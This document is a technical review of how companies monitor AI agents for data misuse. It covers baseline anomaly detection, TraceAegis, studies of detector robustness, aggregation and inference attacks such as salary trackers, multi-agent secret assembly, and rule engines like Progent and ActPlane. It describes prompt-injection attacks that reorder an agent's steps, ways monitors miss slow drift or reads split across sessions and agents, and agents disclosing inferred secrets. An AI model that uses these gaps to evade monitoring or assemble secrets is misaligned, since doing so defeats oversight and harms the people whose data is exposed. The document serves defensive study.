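As presented in March, the system was a pilot that processed sessions in batches. Alerts came 12 to 24 hours after the activity, long after a fast agent could have copied a database. Salesforce planned to score sessions as they ran and automatically stop any whose behaviour was statistically almost impossible. Before doing so, it wanted an internal team to attack the system in a controlled exercise to check that it caught the attacks.

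When the detector raises an alert, a second agent explains the scores in plain English. The team chose a simple scoring method, based on distance from the baseline, so that these explanations would be accurate, and accepted that a more complex model might detect more. This is a reasonable trade for analysts, since an alert such as "this agent read 300 times its usual number of records" gives them something to check.

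The ratio of 60,000 prompts to one alert shows only that the system raises few alerts, though the notes present it as a measure of the system's quality. An agent active every day would cause an alert on average every 400 days or more. A program that picked 30 sessions at random would have the same ratio, and the team tuned the system partly to reach a target number of alerts. Neither the notes nor the other published summaries of the talk report the detector's recall (the share of real problems that it flags) or how many of the 30 alerts were real problems. Salesforce was still collecting analysts' verdicts on past alerts.

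### When the baseline moves

Salesforce updates its baselines every day to follow ordinary changes in how customers use their agents. These updates can also absorb a harmful change that happens slowly. Suppose the fraud agent's baseline covers the last 30 days, and a dishonest employee adds names to her requests so that the average session reads one more record each week. The baseline's average stays about two records behind the current one, so a typical session keeps scoring about 0.5, even after a year, when the agent reads 64 records a session, more than five times as many as at the start.

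A second, fixed baseline would reveal this. Compared with the original average of 12 and standard deviation of 4, a typical session would reach a z-score of 3 after 12 weeks. But the fixed baseline would also flag growth with an innocent cause, such as fraud cases becoming more complicated. Someone would have to investigate and decide whether to accept the new level as normal. Comparing the two baselines every month would replace hundreds of separate alerts with one decision.

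Sudden changes are easier to notice, but they make the old baseline useless. For employees, Salesforce suggests resetting the baseline when someone changes role, or checking their activity against what the new role normally involves. The same applies to an agent that receives new instructions, a new tool or a new language model. But each reset starts another warm-up. If the retailer updated its agent every two weeks and reset the baseline each time, the agent would always be in its 14-day warm-up.

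### Learning the order of tool calls

Counting records can't reveal that an agent did the right things in the wrong order. A support agent that gives out a delivery address and then confirms the customer's identity makes the same tool calls as one that confirms it first. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns which order is normal. It needs only a gateway's log of the tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order, and not the agent's instructions or reasoning.

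One test agent directs patients to the right clinic. It first fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, then asks a tool to recommend departments, and finally fetches a checklist from each recommended department. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact them in either order. A detector that memorised whole sequences would treat the two orders as different behaviours and would flag any combination of departments it had not seen before.

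TraceAegis avoids this by arranging the tools in levels. It starts from the earliest position at which each tool has appeared, then adjusts the levels until they fit all past sessions. The keyword tool goes on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2, and the 18 departments on level 3, where their order doesn't matter. It then splits each session into units that follow one path down the levels. The patient's session becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry. The detector accepts a new combination of units if it has seen each unit before.

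A language model then writes a rule for each unit. For example, it might note that knee pain led to orthopaedics in one session and arm pain did in another, then merge these into a rule that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. When a new session arrives, TraceAegis first checks whether every unit has occurred before. If so, a language model checks whether the circumstances match the rules. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the first check but fail the second.

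Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions followed a new and malicious sequence, such as searching the disk for sensitive files. The other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as recommending psychiatry for back pain. They ran TraceAegis with five language models and compared it with the same models judging sessions without the learned rules.

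The table shows F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of flagged sessions that are real problems). A perfect detector scores 1.

| Language model | Clinic: model alone | Clinic: with TraceAegis | Purchasing: model alone | Purchasing: with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
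| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

TraceAegis improved every model, mostly by finding more of the abnormal sessions. With GPT-OSS-120B on the purchasing agent, recall rose from 49% to 93% while precision fell from 96% to 94%. On that agent, familiar sequences with the wrong content were harder to detect than new sequences. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught all 150 new sequences and 130 of the 150 familiar ones. With Gemma, it caught only 64 of the 150 familiar ones.

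When Liu and colleagues removed the step that splits sessions into units from the clinic detector, its F1 score with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.965 to 0.756, below what the model achieved alone. Without this step, the rules mixed several departments together and left out some of the symptoms. Removing the check of circumstances lowered the score less, to 0.908.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches software for security flaws. The company's testers planted hostile text in files that the agent would read. One attack made the agent write its report before running the check that the report should have described. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such disruptions to the agent's sequence of steps, or 94%. This figure is recall, although Liu and colleagues call it accuracy. They don't report how many of the company's normal sessions TraceAegis flagged.

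In the main test, the clinic results with DeepSeek-V3 imply about ten false alarms in roughly 300 normal sessions. Most of the alarms were correct because about half of the test sessions were abnormal, far more than a company would expect in practice. Both tested agents followed a largely fixed procedure, which makes the order of steps unusually informative. The retailer's support agent handles complaints, refunds and lost parcels, so its harmless sessions would probably vary much more.

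Neither of TraceAegis's two checks counts searches or records. In the retailer's runaway session, the agent searched the customer database 80 times and read 40,000 records. TraceAegis would reduce these searches to one familiar unit. It might detect that the agent had asked for all delayed parcels instead of one, but not how many records it had read. A company worried about bulk reading would also need to count records.

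Liu and colleagues also designed TraceAegis so that new sessions can add relationships between tools but never remove one it has already learned. If an agent gave out an address before the identity check in one past session, the detector may treat that order as normal from then on. To correct this, the company would have to find the bad session, delete it and rebuild the profile. A moving baseline eventually drops old mistakes from its history, but it also absorbs slow changes in behavior.

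### What newer detectors add

Several later detectors use more of the information in a session. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records whether each value in a tool call came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one. It can therefore distinguish an email address the user typed from one that appeared on a web page, even when the order of the calls is the same. It also blocks calls that fall outside the learned pattern, which can prevent damage that an alert after the session would be too late to stop. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a language model to find the step at which a session went wrong, so that a company can stop the agent before the next step. It looks for procedural errors, such as endless loops, redundant steps and invented tool inputs, rather than attacks.

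*AgentSpy* (2026) observes the agent from outside its own process and compares repeated runs. This can reveal the actions of a helper script that the agent started, even though those actions may be missing from the trajectory. TraceAegis would miss them unless they passed through the gateway.

Zavrak's results suggest that a detector needs the content of tool calls as well as their metadata. He trained detectors on harmless and attacked sessions from 80 tasks, using either the content of each call and response or only metadata (the tool's name, a numerical fingerprint of its inputs and the length of the response). He scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The metadata detector scored 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but only 0.64 on new tasks, because it had mostly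 learned which tools belonged to which task. A detector of the same design that used the content scored 0.89 on new tasks.

Salesforce's detector could still work even though it can't read prompts. Its features include which columns an agent read and how much data it took, and Zavrak's metadata had neither. Most of the attacks he studied changed the inputs and responses of tool calls, so they left few traces in the metadata, but bulk copying would leave more.

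### New tools and new models

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed how eleven studies, including those on TraceAegis, *Agent-Sentry* and *TrajAD*, tested their detectors. Liu and colleagues did not test TraceAegis under changed conditions or on a second dataset. Only one of the eleven studies, on a detector called Praetor, tested its detector against attackers who adapt to it.

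To measure how new tools affect detection, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on simulated sessions, some harmless and some hijacked by hostile text. They then hid the names of a growing share of the tools to simulate replacing them with new ones. One detector, which used the sequence of tool names, flagged 4.5% of the harmless sessions when every tool was familiar and 74% when none was. Once about half the tools were unfamiliar, it no longer outperformed a simpler detector that ignored tool names. This was mostly because its training data included no unknown tools, so its response to them was arbitrary.

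Hiding some tool names at random during training largely prevented false alarms caused by new tools. The detector then flagged at most 7% of harmless sessions, however many tools were new. Resetting the threshold worked less well. In a related test, Abbasi and colleagues held back a whole field of work, such as banking or email, along with all its tools, and then set a new threshold using 200 sessions from that field. This reduced alerts, but the sequence detector then found only 12% to 27% of the attacks.

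Training on another organisation's data may be worse still. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on one public collection of sessions and tested them on another, with different tools and attacks. The detectors scored AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing. When trained on other tasks from the second collection, the same five designs scored between 0.74 and 0.996. These detectors learned from labelled attacks, which a baseline doesn't need, so the result may not fully apply to baselines. But it is a reason to doubt any detector that a vendor has trained elsewhere and not tested on the customer's own agents.

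Replacing the language model can change an agent's behaviour even if its tools and tasks stay the same. The second collection includes harmless runs by five models on the same sets of tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash made fewer than two tool calls in 77 of its 132 runs, or 58%, while the other four models did so in about 32% of theirs. A company that switched to or from Gemini 2.0 Flash could therefore see the number of tool calls change suddenly even though nothing was wrong. Before the switch, it could run both models on the same recorded tasks and use the difference to adjust the baseline.

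## How can permitted reads add up to a disclosure?

A baseline can show that an agent is reading more than usual, but the harm depends on what the items reveal together. Quantity alone can be the problem, as with the retailer's customer list. A company's complete phone directory, for example, would help a fraudster pose as a colleague, even though one phone number reveals little.

A few items can be enough to reveal a secret if they are of different kinds. Suppose the retailer is secretly negotiating to buy a competitor in Leeds. The finance director's travel bookings show three trips to Leeds in a month, and the legal department's list of folders includes one with the competitor's name. The chief executive's calendar has a day in November marked for an "announcement". None of these records mentions a merger, but an agent that reads all three could work it out.

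Database researchers drew this distinction decades ago. *NCSC Technical Report* (Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, 1996), a review for the US National Computer Security Center, uses "cardinal aggregation" for many items of the same type, such as phone numbers, and "data association" for different items that become sensitive when connected, such as an employee's name and salary. It takes its definition of aggregation from Lunt's *Aggregation and Inference* (1989), under which an organisation has explicitly classified a collection more strictly than the items in it. Inference requires no such decision. Perhaps nobody has considered what the travel bookings, folder list and calendar reveal together, and the merger itself may not appear in any database the agent can read.

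A detector that counts records can find the copied directory but not the merger, because three reads is normal for almost any task.

### Ten salaries and one subtraction

The simplest inferences need only arithmetic. Suppose a company lets its agent report salary totals but not individual salaries. A manager asks for the total for a department of ten people, and the agent answers 700,000. She then asks for the total without the staff who joined this year, and the agent answers 620,000. Only one person joined this year, so she can work out that his salary is 80,000. The agent never looked up or reported that figure, and its log contains two permitted totals.

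Refusing totals for small groups would not help here, because these groups contain ten and nine people. In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed that such limits almost always fail. Their example is a college with 12 employees, where Dodd is the only woman among the computer science professors. The database refuses any query that matches fewer than two people. It must also refuse any that matches more than ten, because someone could otherwise subtract the total for the other 11 employees ($179,000) from the total for all 12 ($194,000) and learn that Dodd earns $15,000.

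A user can still get around both limits by subtracting one total from another. The five women earn $90,000 in total, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000. The difference is again Dodd's $15,000. Denning and colleagues call the description of those four women an individual tracker because it isolates one person.

An individual tracker has to be rebuilt for each new target, but a general tracker works for everyone. It can be any group of moderate size. If the database has *n* people and refuses queries that match fewer than *k* or more than *n* − *k* of them, a general tracker must contain between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people. At the college, *n* is 12 and *k* is 2, so any group of four to eight will do. Using the seven men, a user can calculate:

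Dodd's salary = (men and Dodd) + (women, including Dodd) − (everyone)

Dodd's salary = $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000

The first two groups together count Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for everyone from their combined total leaves her salary. The database would refuse a query for all 12 people, but the user can get that total by adding the men's $104,000 to the women's $90,000.

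Denning and colleagues proved that almost all databases have a general tracker and argued that finding one is usually easy. Query limits strict enough to prevent trackers would block so many queries that the database would be of little use for statistics. They concluded that a database cannot keep every record secret and also give exact statistics for any group a user chooses. One alternative is to add small random errors to the answers. This may suit a census, but not a manager who needs the correct payroll total.

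### Checking the history of answers

Since each query is harmless alone, the company could check whether the next answer would complete a disclosure. *Secure Databases* (1979) notes that access controls don't take into account what a system has already given out. Query auditing keeps a record of those answers. In the salary example, each answer becomes an equation. In one, ten unknown salaries add up to 700,000, and in the other, nine of them add up to 620,000. If a salary can be any number, a program can quickly work out whether the equations determine any one salary.

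Auditing is much harder for yes-or-no facts, such as whether an employee has received a disciplinary warning. If two employees have two warnings between them, and nobody can have more than one, then both have been warned. If the two values could be any number, a total of two would reveal nothing about either person. The auditor therefore has to consider which combinations of yes and no fit all the answers, and for 40 employees there are more than a trillion combinations.

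*Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) describes a proof by Kleinberg and others that auditing totals of yes-or-no facts is coNP-complete. No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result concerns the hardest cases, so a program might still audit a small department quickly. Jonsson and Krokhin worked out which types of query always allow fast auditing. They also studied whether answers narrow a fact down to a few possible values, since learning that a salary is either 79,000 or 80,000 is nearly as revealing as learning it exactly.

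Query auditing finds only facts that follow with certainty from the answers. The merger is what Ashby and colleagues call a probabilistic inference, because the finance director might be visiting a supplier in Leeds and the folder might concern a trademark dispute. An auditor would have to estimate the likelihood of a merger after each read and decide when it becomes too high. Emails, calendars and contracts don't provide neat equations for calculating that likelihood.

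### The Chinese Wall policy

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) described a simpler way to use a user's access history. It follows a rule for financial firms that an analyst with inside knowledge of one company may not advise its competitors. The firm's computer system groups files by company and puts competing companies in the same conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may open any company's files. Once she opens Oil Company A's files, the system refuses her access to Oil Company B's, and it would do the reverse if she had started with B. She can still open Bank A's files because the bank is in a different class.

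The decision depends on the files' classes and on a table of who has opened what. Ordinary clearances don't contain that history. Brewer and Nash give the example of an analyst who falls ill and whose files management wants to give to a colleague. Management needs to know which files she has already opened, and her clearance lists only those she is allowed to open.

The policy also restricts writing. If one analyst copied Oil Company A's data into Bank A's files, a colleague who had read Oil Company B's files could read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore let a user write to a company's files only if she can't read any other company's data, except data disguised to hide which company it concerns. An agent that reads from many stores and posts summaries to a shared channel would regularly break this rule.

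Brewer and Nash insist that the Chinese Wall must apply to the human user, not to each program she runs. Otherwise, she could open Oil Company A's files in one program and Oil Company B's in another. A company that starts a new access history for every agent or session has the same problem. An employee could ask one agent about the travel bookings and another about the legal folders, then combine the answers herself.

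### What agents change

The older research assumed that a person suspected a secret and went looking for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that agents are designed to combine information from different sources, and that they do this by reasoning in ordinary language instead of comparing statistics from one fixed database. A company's agent might search customer records, support tickets, internal messages and code changes for a single answer. Restricting each tool separately doesn't limit what the agent can work out by combining their results.

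An agent that keeps notes can combine what it reads in different sessions. It could read the travel bookings on Monday and the legal folders on Thursday, with nothing suspicious in either session. It could also pass a summary to another agent. The second agent would then have information about the trips without having read a booking, so the booking system's log wouldn't show that it had this information.

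An agent's tool calls alone can reveal something about the person who gave it the task. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) examines how an observer who can't read a user's conversation might infer personal attributes from the agent's ordinary calls. For example, repeated searches for a clinic's opening hours and the bus route to it could suggest an illness. Anyone who can read the logs a company keeps to detect inference could therefore use them to infer personal details about users.

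### Secrets assembled from several agents

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether agents can stop someone from assembling a secret from their separate answers. The 119 scenarios used invented data and covered both harmful and harmless conclusions. Each defending agent held one table. In one example, the tables linked customer numbers to names, customer numbers to purchases, and products to health conditions through insurance claims. An attacker who questioned all the agents could work out that John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, was monitoring himself for heart trouble.

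The attacking agent asked one question at a time, and each defender could answer or refuse. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for every scenario, so the test measured whether the defenders would give away the pieces, not whether an attacker could work out which pieces it needed. In the harmless scenarios, the questioning agent also had to combine several answers, so a defender that refused everything would fail.

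Six defences were tested with three language models. For each, the table shows, as percentages, how often the attacker failed to learn the secret, followed by how often the harmless task succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons from its own table | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also has a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
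| Has the list and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also estimates what the questioner knows | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| One defender votes several times | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Defenders share histories and vote | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

When Qwen3-32B had only its own table, it showed no sign of telling harmful questions from harmless ones. The attacker failed in 31.1% of the harmful scenarios, and the harmless task failed just as often. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern. Some of the secrets may have stayed hidden only because the agents made mistakes.

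Seeing past questions raised the share of secrets GPT-5 protected from 75.9% to 92.1%, but it made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not help Qwen3-32B. Recording past questions is therefore not enough if the model checking them can't recognise where they are leading. Asking the models to estimate what the questioner already knew protected far more secrets, but Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro then completed fewer harmless tasks.

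When the defenders shared their histories, a single vote to refuse could block an answer. This protected 86% to 90% of secrets and let 66% to 70% of harmless tasks succeed. A stricter measure counts a pair of scenarios as a success only if the secret stayed safe and the matching harmless task succeeded. The best result on that measure was 61.8%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with shared histories.

Real attackers would rarely start with a correct plan, so these leak rates are higher than a real attacker of this ability would usually achieve. However, the attacker always used Qwen3-32B, and a stronger model might combine the answers better or phrase its questions less suspiciously.

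### Disclosure without an attacker

An agent can also reveal a secret while helping with an innocent request. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee who asks an assistant to prepare his weekly expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge in his bank statement and a matching lunch in his calendar. His contacts show that the guest recruits for a competitor, and his search history includes "non-compete validity". The agent then sends his manager an expense report that suggests he is looking for another job.

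Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 invented cases, each by splitting a secret into two to five pieces. They put each piece in the output of a different tool, along with something the task required, so the agent couldn't do its job without seeing the pieces. No single output was enough to reveal the secret. The agent chose from six tools, received stored outputs from the ones it selected, and wrote an answer.

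A language model judged whether each answer completed the task and whether it stated or clearly implied the secret. A second model reviewed those judgements. People checked a random 30% of the cases and agreed with the judgements 90.3% of the time.

Across six models, the agents completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the secret in 88.6% of cases. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% for secrets split into two pieces to 93.4% for secrets split into five. The rate stayed above 80% when Qiao and colleagues removed the unnecessary tools, let the agent collect the outputs one at a time, or looked only at the cases with the fewest obvious verbal clues.

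Telling the models to include only what the task required helped only a little. When four of the models answered without a separate reasoning stage, the instruction lowered the average share of secrets they disclosed from 89.4% to 87.1%. With reasoning turned on, it lowered the share from 81.4% to 69.8%. Qiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to leave out unnecessary conclusions, which reduced disclosures from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of 500 cases.

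Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't show how often agents disclose secrets at work, because every case contained a secret for the agent to find. In one case, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B chose the same two tools and received identical data. Both correctly confirmed that two records matched, but only Qwen3-32B added that a code in them referred to custody and a court outcome. A detector that monitored only the reads could not have distinguished the two sessions.

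In 440 of 4,000 runs, the secret appeared in the agents' written reasoning but not in the answer. A company that logs its agents' reasoning may therefore be storing conclusions that the agents left out of their answers.

### Running totals weighted by sensitivity

The simplest detector of aggregation gives each item a number of points according to its sensitivity label and adds up the points as the agent reads:

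Total = sum of (points for each label × number of new items with that label)

A running total counts an item only the first time the agent reads it, so the log must identify individual records. Salesforce's detector also measures breadth and sensitivity, but it compares them with past behaviour. The running total can use a fixed limit instead, so it is useful for a new agent with no history.

In the invented session below, a manager asks the retailer's office agent to find a day when all eight directors can meet. Public items score 0, internal items 1 and confidential items 5. The detector raises an alert at 100 points.

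| Step | What the agent reads | Label | New items | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List of public holidays | Public | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The directors' calendars | Internal | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | The directors' travel bookings | Confidential | 12 | 60 | 68 |
| 4 | The same calendars again | Internal | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| 5 | The legal department's folder list, to look for deadlines | Confidential | 1 | 5 | 73 |
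| 6 | Meeting room bookings | Internal | 30 | 30 | 103 |

The agent can infer the merger by step 5, when the total is only 73. Thirty harmless room bookings then trigger the alert at step 6. An analyst who examined the whole session might still notice the problem, but only by luck.

The point total is much better at catching large numbers of reads. If customer records are confidential, the support agent that read 40,000 of them would pass the limit at the twentieth record. Its first page of 500 results would score 2,500 points, so the detector could raise an alert after the first of its 80 searches. The detector would miss the salary subtraction, because the two internal salary totals would score only 2 points, even though together they reveal a confidential salary.

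The limit also has to suit the agent. The fraud agent reads an average of 12 customer records per session, which adds up to 60 points. With the moderately long tail described earlier, it would read 20 or more records in about 4% of sessions. At 500 sessions a day, that would cause about 20 alerts a day without any wrongdoing. Raising the agent's limit to 200 points would avoid most of these alerts, but would also let the agent read 39 records in a session without triggering one.

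The point values are a matter of judgement. If a confidential item gets 5 points and an internal one gets 1, five room bookings count the same as one director's travel booking, and few people would agree with that in every case. *Authorization Architectures* lists query budgets, which limit how much an agent may ask for, among several possible research directions and treats none of them as settled.

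### Forbidden combinations of sources

A company can instead list sources that nobody should combine. The retailer might ask for an alert whenever someone outside the legal team, or an agent working for that person, reads the directors' calendars, their travel bookings and the legal folder list within 30 days. This detector would raise an alert at step 5. It needs only a record of which sources each person and agent has used, much like the table in the Chinese Wall policy.

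A program can quickly check every combination of sources, but somebody has to decide which ones are dangerous. This is difficult because 50 sources can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A very specific rule can also reveal the secret it protects, since a security analyst who sees an alert named after the competitor would learn about the deal. Broader rules avoid this but would flag ordinary work, such as an assistant's agent arranging the directors' trips and meetings every day.

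Patil and colleagues gave the defending agents a list of sensitive combinations, but this barely helped Qwen3-32B or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to recognise from the wording of each question that an answer would help complete a combination. An ordinary program that checks which sources an agent has used can apply the list exactly, so the result isn't evidence against using one.

### Following labels to the output

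A secret that an agent reads does less harm if it stays within the session, so a company can also track what leaves. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning distinguish access controls, which limit what a user may read, from flow controls, which limit where the data may go next. For an agent, the gateway could label each result with its source and sensitivity. Anything the agent wrote afterwards would inherit the labels of everything it had read. Before the agent sent a message, the gateway would check the message's labels against what the recipient may see.

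The gateway needs to keep the complete list of a message's sources so that it can give certain combinations a stricter label than any single source. If it kept only the strictest label, and the travel bookings, folder list and calendars were all confidential, a message combining them would be labelled only confidential, even though it could reveal the merger, which only a few directors and lawyers know about.

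This method tends to label harmless messages as sensitive. After step 5, the office agent might reply, "Thursday 19 November is free." The message would carry the legal department's label even though it contains nothing from the folder list. If the gateway blocked every such message, the agent would soon be useless. If the gateway allowed labels to be removed, a person or program would have to read each message and decide whether it revealed anything. The two sessions with identical data in Qiao and colleagues' study would carry identical labels, although only one disclosed the secret.

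A company can measure where its agents disclose too much. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) counts how often an agent gives a tool information the tool shouldn't receive, as a share of the opportunities to do so. If an agent sends ten notifications, and each could contain any of four forbidden details, there are 40 opportunities, so six disclosures would give a rate of 15%. The benchmark calculates this rate for each tool because the risk is often concentrated in a few places, such as support tickets, notifications and shared notes. A company could check those outputs first.

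### Comparing what the agent read with what it needed

The detector can also compare the data an agent reads with the data its task requires. For a question about a late parcel, the retailer might expect the agent to read one customer record, one order and one tracking result. Anything else counts as excess. This comparison would flag the runaway session at once and could flag the folder list at step 5, since finding a free day doesn't normally require legal files. It would accept the 40,000 records read for the kettle recall, which a running total would flag.

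Specifying what data an agent should need for each task is as hard as narrowing its permissions to fit that task. A detector could use a language model to predict what the task needs, but then its alerts would depend on how accurate those predictions are. Qiao and colleagues mention a related system, AirGapAgent, which prevents an agent from accessing data that its task doesn't require.

Even a perfect list of necessary data would not prevent the disclosures in their experiment, because each piece of the secret came with information the task required. An agent that read only the necessary sources would still see every piece. The excess appeared in the answer, so to detect it, the company would need to compare the answer with what the recipient needed. The manager, for example, needed to know the cost and purpose of the lunch but did not need a theory about the employee's career.

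### What the measurements leave out

All four methods measure what an agent reads or writes, but a disclosure also depends on what the recipient already knows. Ashby and colleagues note that many researchers simplified the problem by assuming that people draw conclusions only from the database. People also use common sense, knowledge of their trade and information from elsewhere. Even missing data can be revealing, such as when a director's calendar suddenly becomes empty. If a newspaper reports that the competitor in Leeds is looking for a buyer, the finance director's travel bookings may be enough to reveal the merger, but the bookings score 60 points both before and after the article appears.

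Nobody can list every conclusion that someone might draw from a company's data. Patil et al. and Qiao et al. could measure leaks because they had planted the secrets themselves. A company could plant secrets to test how well its detector finds them, but the result would not show what share of all possible disclosures the detector catches.

Missing labels make the totals too low. If an employee pastes a pay table into an unlabelled chat, a detector that gives unlabelled items no points won't count it. Giving each unlabelled item 1 point would make the pay table count only as much as the canteen menu. Labels can also become outdated. The folder with the competitor's name may have been harmless when a lawyer created it for a trademark dispute, then become sensitive when the merger talks began.

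A total for each session, like a simple count of records, misses collection spread over several sessions. Adding up each person's session totals would reveal it, but would also combine months of ordinary work. An agent that remembers earlier sessions keeps what it learned, but its total resets to zero at the start of each session. If it passes its findings to a second agent in one internal message, the second agent's total rises by only one point.

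Splitting the work between people creates the same gap. According to lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, tracking each user's query history takes a lot of resources and fails when users cooperate, and people can combine information outside the database by talking to each other. Two employees could each ask an agent for half of the directors' travel bookings and then share the results, and neither agent's log would show that anyone had seen the whole list.

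## How is a breach of company policy recognised?

Some breaches do not show up in a comparison with a baseline or in a running total. The retailer's support agent that skipped the identity check still read one record per session, as it always had. Skipping the check was a breach only because the company's own rule required it. To find such breaches automatically, a company must turn each written rule into a check that a program can apply to a tool call.

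### Five facts behind one rule

Suppose the rule is "Do not send customer data to a supplier without a signed agreement." The retailer's warehouse agent is about to email a spreadsheet called "Saturday run" to a courier firm. To apply the rule, a program needs answers to five questions.

| Question | Where the retailer keeps the answer |
|---|---|
| Does the call send anything outside the company? | The tool's name and the recipient's address, both in the call |
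| Is the recipient a supplier? | The purchasing department's supplier list |
| Does the spreadsheet contain customer data? | The file, its sensitivity label, or the log of what the agent read to make it |
| Has the supplier signed an agreement that is still in force? | The legal department's contract database |
| Does the agreement cover this kind of data? | The text of the contract |

The program can answer only the first question from the tool call. The other records may be wrong or out of date, for instance if the courier has signed but the scan is still in a lawyer's inbox. The program's author also has to decide what the rule means, since "signed agreement" could mean any purchase contract or only one that governs personal data.

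In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often written rules omit information needed to check compliance. They collected coding agents' instruction files from 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules among 2,116 statements. A program could in principle check 83% of the rules by observing the agent's actions or the files it wrote. The rest concerned matters such as tone and reasoning.

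Only 26% of the checkable rules named every command, file and pattern involved. 64% depended on facts about the project, such as which command runs its tests, and 9% on facts about the current task, such as whether the user had given approval. Rules that connect several events were the least complete, with 95% missing something. The supplier rule is one of these, because it connects an earlier read to a later email. Language models assigned these categories, and people checked a sample of 100. A company's data policy is probably vaguer than instructions for programmers, so even fewer of its rules may be ready to use.

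### Progent checks the tool call

Toyoda and colleagues note that the policy engines in commercial gateways often check tool calls against rules written in general policy languages such as Rego and Cedar. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule language designed for agents. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the call's arguments, such as a maximum payment or a list of recipients. A rule can also specify whether, after a refusal, the system ends the session, asks the user, or returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

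For each tool call, Progent first checks the rules that forbid the tool, then those that allow it. If no rule matches, it refuses the call. Progent doesn't use a language model for this decision, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

The retailer could write its supplier rule for Progent in at least two ways. It could allow email only to its own staff and to a list of suppliers with signed agreements, but then the agent couldn't ask a new supplier for a price. Or it could forbid email to unlisted suppliers only when the text contains something that looks like a customer number. The price enquiry would then go through, but so would a message containing customers' names and addresses without customer numbers.

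Progent's conditions can refer only to a tool call's arguments and to fixed values, so the list of suppliers is a copy of the contract database from when someone last updated the rule. If the courier's agreement expires in March and nobody changes the list, Progent will still allow the emails in April.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, not breaches of company rules, on two collections of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and ASB. A language model wrote rules for each task from the user's request. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 70.3% of those on ASB succeeded. With it, 1.0% and 3.9% did, and the agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled harmless ones, and handwritten rules stopped all of them.

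Toyoda and colleagues cite a separate study in which attackers adapted to Progent and the defence held, though the study used only one attack template. None of these tests measured how faithfully anyone can translate a company's policy into Progent's language.

### ActPlane checks what programs do

An engine that checks tool calls can't check what a script does after the agent starts it. ActPlane, the kernel control in Toyoda and colleagues' coverage test, therefore checks actions in the operating system. Each ActPlane rule specifies a source of information (a program, file or network address), an operation, an effect and a reason. The effect can be to notify the agent, block the operation before it happens, or kill the program that performed it.

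A rule can also depend on earlier events. In one example from a real project, an agent may save a new version of the software only if the tests have passed since the last change to the code. If the agent edits the code after running the tests, it must run them again before saving.

Like the gateway described earlier, ActPlane uses labels that follow data, but it attaches them to programs and files. A rule can stop any program that has read the retailer's customer export from connecting to an outside address, even if the agent's script first copies the data through three files.

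These labels can also restrict harmless programs, such as one that opened the export only to count its rows. The kernel can show that a program connected to the company's mail server, but not who will receive the email. Progent can check the recipient but not the script, so the retailer might need both.

The agent can write its own ActPlane rules, since it has usually read the project and knows which command runs the tests. It can't weaken rules that the company loaded before the agent started, so those still apply if an attacker takes over the agent, though the agent's own rules may not.

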